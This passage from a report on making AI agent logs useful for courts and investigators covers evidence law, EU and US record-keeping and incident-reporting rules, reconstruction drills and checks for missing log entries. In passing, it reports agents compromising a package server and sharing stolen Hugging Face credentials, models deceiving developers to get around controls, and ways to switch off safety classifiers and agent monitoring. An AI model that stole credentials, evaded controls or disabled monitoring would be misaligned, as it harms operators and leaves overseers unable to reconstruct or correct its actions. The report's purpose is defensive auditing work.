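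Such disputes are still rare. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 surveyed judges (about 1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The committee cited the survey as one reason to wait.

### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

English criminal courts are more favourable to the keeper of a log, because they presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A party relying on computer evidence in a criminal case used to have to show that the computer had been working properly. The Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 removed that requirement, and the common-law presumption applied instead. According to the Expert Witness Institute, if someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it wasn't.

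This arrangement is weak because the challenger often needs the other side's records to show a fault. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local post office branches, were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Horizon had faults that could make money appear to be missing. In 2019 the High Court also found that staff at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An Act of Parliament quashed convictions in bulk on May 24, 2024.

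The Horizon cases involved problems of both accuracy and attribution, because accounts that looked complete could contain entries that nobody in the branch had made. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have helped the defendants, such as lists of known errors and logs of remote access. An operator that wants a court to trust its agent logs should therefore keep the recorder's fault reports, its configuration changes, and a log of everyone who could write to the record, and be ready to disclose them.

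In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked whether to change the presumption. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. An agent's action log would be hard to classify because a transcript contains both kinds. The host machine's list of programs looks like recorded evidence, whereas an agent's explanation of why it started them is clearly generated.

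Parliament has since debated the issue without replacing the presumption. In February 2026, the law reform charity JUSTICE supported an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have set admissibility requirements for computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that Baroness Chakrabarti raised the issue again in the House of Lords on March 10. In the same debate, another speaker complained that the presumption would stay in place and asked the minister to pursue reform through the rules of criminal and civil procedure. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister, Lord Stockwood, saying that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". The ministry still lists its consultation as closed, with no outcome.

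During the Bill's passage, Lord Arbuthnot argued that computer evidence is hearsay, and that presuming it reliable goes far beyond admitting it, according to Parallel Parliament. In English law, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 already deals with part of this problem. If a machine's statement depends on information from a person, a criminal court can't accept the statement as proof of a fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. If the retailer's agent reported that the deleted accounts were all test accounts, its report would depend on the sentence a person had written in the wiki. To use the report as proof, the retailer would have to show that this false sentence was true.

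### Record-keeping and reporting laws

Evidence rules affect how useful a log is in a dispute. A few newer laws also require companies to keep logs or report incidents, but they apply to a limited range of systems and don't specify most of how logs should be designed.

| Law | Start date | Duty to keep logs | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime | None |
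| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | As above | Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Deployers must inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, as above | None | Providers have up to 15 days, 10 after a death, and 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | No rule for agent logs | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
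| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | No rule for agent logs | 72 hours |

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones the EU's duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to the later dates. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them also start on the later dates. Article 55 of the Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay.

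Whether a system is "high-risk" depends mainly on its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. An agent that tidies a customer database probably wouldn't qualify, however much damage it did. But if some of the retailer's customers live in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation treats the accidental destruction of their data as a breach. The retailer would usually have to report the breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

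Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It doesn't prescribe a format, list the fields for each tool call or require tamper-evident storage. It is more specific only about certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the time of each use and the people who checked the results. A provider could therefore meet the general requirement with a log that omits the exact model input or the command as executed.

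Six months is also too short for some investigations. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, more than six months later. The duty covers only logs under a company's control, so a deployer doesn't have to keep the raw reasoning that its model provider holds. EU data protection law can require a shorter period for personal data, but it allows a company to keep data it needs for legal claims.

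The two American laws apply to developers of the largest models, not to ordinary companies that use them. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk. They must also report theft of a model's weights, tampering with the weights, or loss of control of a model if it leads to death or injury. The duty also applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception.

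The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the last category seems likely to fit. To decide whether it does, a developer would have to establish whether its agents deceived it and what they were trying to achieve. It would probably need the agents' reasoning traces to do this. Neither law requires a developer to keep those traces, so a developer with poor logs may be unable to tell whether it has to report the incident.

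Short deadlines also force companies to report before they understand an incident. OpenAI found on July 5 that agents had compromised its package server. A 72-hour limit starting then would have expired on July 8, two days before agents shared the first working Hugging Face credentials, so the first report would have described a problem on an internal server. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report followed by a full one, and a company that does this should keep each version with the evidence available at the time.

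Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Changing the system prompt to test a theory, or retraining the model, before informing them could break this rule. A provider that has saved the model version, scaffold and settings can run such tests on a copy and leave the original unchanged.

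## Testing whether the logs are good enough

A log can meet every written requirement and still be inadequate for investigating an incident. An operator can check for this with little effort by staging a harmless incident and asking investigators to reconstruct it from the log.

### A reconstruction drill

Suppose the retailer makes a copy of its agent system and fills the customer table with invented people. The recorders, permissions and deletion schedules match production. One employee, the drill's author, plans a run with 20 actions and 12 lasting effects. In this run, an orchestrator reads a misleading wiki page and starts a sub-agent. A compaction removes a warning, a tool call times out and runs twice, and a script deletes 300 rows and copies a storage token into a shared folder. A background program deletes 12 more rows after the run has ended. The ordinary maintenance job runs at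 the same time, so the investigators have a plausible but wrong explanation to rule out.

A real model might not follow the plan. The author can replace it with a small program that returns prepared replies, while the scaffold, sandbox and database run as normal. Events then follow the plan, but the drill produces no provider records or genuine reasoning, so the retailer should also hold some drills with the real model. In those drills, the author establishes what happened from disk images and an extra recorder that the investigators never see.

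The investigators start three days later because the first real complaint took that long to arrive and the delay gives clean-up routines time to delete what they normally would. They receive a complaint from an invented customer and the logs they could get in a real inquiry. At least one investigator should be new to the scaffold. They cite the log entries behind each finding and mark anything they can't determine from the records as unresolved.

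| Measure | How to score it | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions recovered | Planned actions found, with enough detail to repeat them | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Order | Pairs of recovered actions in the right order | 90% | 129 of 136 (95%) |
| Attribution | Recovered actions traced to the run, model version, credential and person | All | 12 of 17 |
| Effects found | Data, credentials, programs and files affected | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
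| False findings | Findings that the plan contradicts | None | 2 of 28 |
| Time | Hours until the investigators report the exposed token, and until they finish | 4 and 24 | 5 and 19 |

Seventeen actions form 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 pairs. One action placed seven positions too late puts seven pairs in the wrong order, so a single bad timestamp could have caused the whole loss here.

The author should then search the logs for the three missing actions. If the entries are there, the retailer needs a better index or more practice. If they aren't, either a recorder missed the actions or a clean-up routine deleted the entries. The author should also list each overlooked action individually, because overlooking a stolen token matters far more than overlooking a directory listing.

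False findings can do more damage than gaps, since the company may act on them. In this drill, the investigators wrongly blamed the maintenance job for the 12 later deletions. They also concluded that the token was unused, although the author had used it to read a file from a store that doesn't log reads. The correct answer was "unresolved", and the scoring should accept it whenever the logs don't contain enough evidence to answer a question, so that investigators aren't given a reason to guess.

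A second team can then investigate the same incident without the scaffold's log. Hugging Face was in roughly that position in July 2026. How far the score drops shows how much the retailer could still establish from its other records. AI analysts can run extra rounds with little human effort, though someone still has to check their findings against the plan.

### The five conditions in *Auditable Agents*

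Most of the drill's measures correspond to conditions that Nian and colleagues consider necessary for a defensible audit:

| Condition | The auditor's question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded, including retries, approvals and handoffs, and how much is missing |
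| Policy checkability | Can the record show whether the agent complied? | Share of rules that the record can decide, and the time from a violation to a verdict |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility, and the average length recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A scale from 0 (no protection) through append-only and hash-chained to 3 (signed), and the cost of checking |

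A system has to reach a chosen threshold on every condition, so strong integrity can't make up for missing attribution. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the thresholds. The highest level on their integrity scale is signed logs, so an operator should add a higher level for logs that it anchors with an outside witness.

Their April 2026 paper supports the framework with three sets of evidence. In the first, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 security problems. It rated 269 of them critical, and 64% of the total involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that insecure systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a tool with unsafe input can still have a complete log, so the count doesn't measure how much these projects record.

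The second set concerns Aegis, a firewall that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason to leave out such records. The records identified the immediate caller but only part of any longer chain of delegation.

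The third set tests whether investigators can work out which agent was responsible when the logs are missing. Implicit execution tracing gives each agent's word choices a faint statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each part of a finished text, even without names or turn boundaries. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored only about 22% to 24% on a measure of agent-level attribution, compared with 0% to 4% for the alternatives.

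Scores that low might suggest a lead, but they are far too weak a basis for assigning blame. The operator also has to set up the patterns before the incident and control how the model picks its words, which a company using a hosted model usually can't do. Even then, the method applies only to text that agents wrote, so it can't show what a script deleted or whether anyone approved the deletion.

All three tools come from the same research group, and nobody has yet used the framework for a complete audit of one system. Nian and colleagues say that such an audit would require known violations, a full set of records and an evaluator. A drill provides all of these on a small scale. Nian and colleagues also propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure form with one question for each condition and a sixth question about what happens when logs are missing. The result of the drill's second round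 would answer the sixth question well.

### Records that exist but don't answer the question

Many reviews of logging only check that the right kinds of record exist. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this the container fallacy and measures how often it misleads. The benchmark contains 64 synthetic cases, each with a decision by an agent, one type of record, such as a trace, policy log or delegation token, and a question about the decision. The benchmark degrades the records in eight ways. A scoring method has to judge whether the record is sufficient to establish properties such as who acted, under what authority and on what basis.

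*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) compares methods of checking whether records can answer a given question. Methods that checked only for a trace or a valid format accepted records that couldn't answer the question in 75% of cases. Checking for a ledger, a running list of events, led to the same error in 50%. Solozobov's own method, which looks for each property separately, never made this error, but its average accuracy was only 56.25%.

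Zero overclaiming is easy to achieve, since a method that rejected every record would also achieve it. The accuracy figure suggests that Solozobov's method often rejects records that are good enough. The cases are also artificial, and fixed rules rather than human judges determine the right answers. Still, the benchmark supports a practical rule for reviewers, which is to test a log by using it to answer a specific question about a specific action, such as "Who approved the deletion at 19:07?", rather than a general one like "Do we log approvals?"

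### Estimating how much is missing

Drills measure losses in a staged incident, but an operator can estimate losses in real use by comparing two sources that should contain the same events. Suppose that on one day the scaffold recorded 940 commands, the host machine recorded 970, and 920 appear in both records. The scaffold's record then contains about 95% of the commands in the host's record, and the host's contains about 98% of those in the scaffold's.

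The overlap also gives an estimate of the commands that neither recorded. If the sources contain *a* and *b* events and share *m*, the estimated number missing from both is

*(a − m)(b − m) / m = (20 × 50) / 920 ≈ 1*

This assumes that the two recorders fail independently. If one network fault stopped both recorders for an hour, the true number could be in the hundreds, but the formula would still give about 1.

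When there are too many records to match them all, investigators can check a random sample, as Wijk and colleagues did with 100 messages from the July 2026 board. They traced 93 to the exact tool call, linked six to an agent in the transcripts without finding the call, and could not trace the remaining one.

A different sample would have given a slightly different result. For a share *p* found in a sample of *n*, a standard 95% range (the Wilson interval) is

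*( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )*, with *z* = 1.96

For 93 of 100, the range is about 86% to 97%, which fits the investigators' conclusion that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of that activity. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because the range for 99 of 100 starts just under 95%.

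Even a small sample can reveal a large gap. When Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, they checked 15 messages related to the attack and could trace three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. Six of 15 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 20% to 64%, so the set was not nearly complete, though the size of the gap remained uncertain. OpenAI then checked about 300 messages and traced 25%. The increase from three to six shows that a failed search doesn't prove a record is missing, so such samples tend to underestimate completeness.

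The sample of 100 has blind spots that no larger sample from the same board would remove:

- It can't include messages that agents deleted before OpenAI copied the board, or messages they exchanged elsewhere.
- It can't reveal an agent that read the board without posting. An agent that posted once among tens of thousands of messages would almost certainly escape it too.
- It shows whether a transcript contains the call that wrote a message, but not whether the transcript's other entries are true or complete.

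A sample can also miss rare losses by chance. If a fault affected one message in a hundred, a random sample of 100 messages would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of including none of the affected ones. An operator should therefore check every deletion, payment and use of a powerful credential, and sample only the routine actions.

### Checks that run continuously

A recorder can break the day after a successful drill, so the retailer also needs automatic checks. The simplest is a program that looks for gaps in the log's sequence numbers. Entries sometimes arrive late, so the program might wait five minutes before reporting a missing number. When a run ends, the program confirms that every number up to the final count appears exactly once. If gaps suddenly increase after a software update, the update is probably the cause.

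Silence is harder to interpret, because the recorder may have failed or may have had nothing to record. If a database's recorder writes ten entries a minute on average, at random times, the chance of an empty minute is *e*⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. An alarm set to go off after one silent minute would give a false alarm about every 15 days, and one set for two silent minutes almost never would. Some recorders may have nothing to write all night, so the retailer has to rely on regular signals from them to know they are still working. It should also count entries separately for each source, because a busy source can hide the loss of a quiet one in a combined total.

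Planted events test the whole path from the action to the log store. Every hour, a test agent could open a harmless file with a random name, and a program could then look for that name in the scaffold's, the sandbox's and the gateway's records. If a fault drops a fraction *f* of entries at random, the chance that at least one of *k* planted events goes missing is

*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

With 5% of entries lost and 24 test events a day, the retailer has a 71% chance of noticing the loss within a day and a 98% chance within three. It should keep the list of random names outside the log rather than label the events "test", since someone might be tempted to filter out labeled events before they reach storage.

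The retailer should also test its tamper checks. Each month, a program can make two altered copies of a day's log. In the first, it changes one entry, deletes another and cuts off the end. In the second, it edits an entry and recomputes all the hashes. The checker should reject both altered copies and accept an untouched one. If it accepts the copy with recomputed hashes, it probably isn't comparing the log with the outside anchor.

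Planted events have to travel by every route that real traffic takes, as a failure at Anthropic shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. On the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Claude, a flag meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A test event sent through the public product would not have revealed it.

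Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The red-teamers had in effect been sending test events for months, so an alert that fired when none of their attempts appeared in the classifiers' log would probably have exposed the fault much earlier.

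The gap also affected Anthropic's public risk rating: in February 2026 the company rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms, and it has since corrected the rating to low. Its monitoring of internal agents has similar weaknesses. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that there are simple ways to disable this monitoring and argues that doing so should set off a loud alarm.

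Blocking and recording should therefore have separate switches, and using either should create an entry in a log that neither switch controls. The retailer can test this by turning off each safeguard in its copy of the system, sending an event that the safeguard would normally block, and checking that the event still reaches the log.
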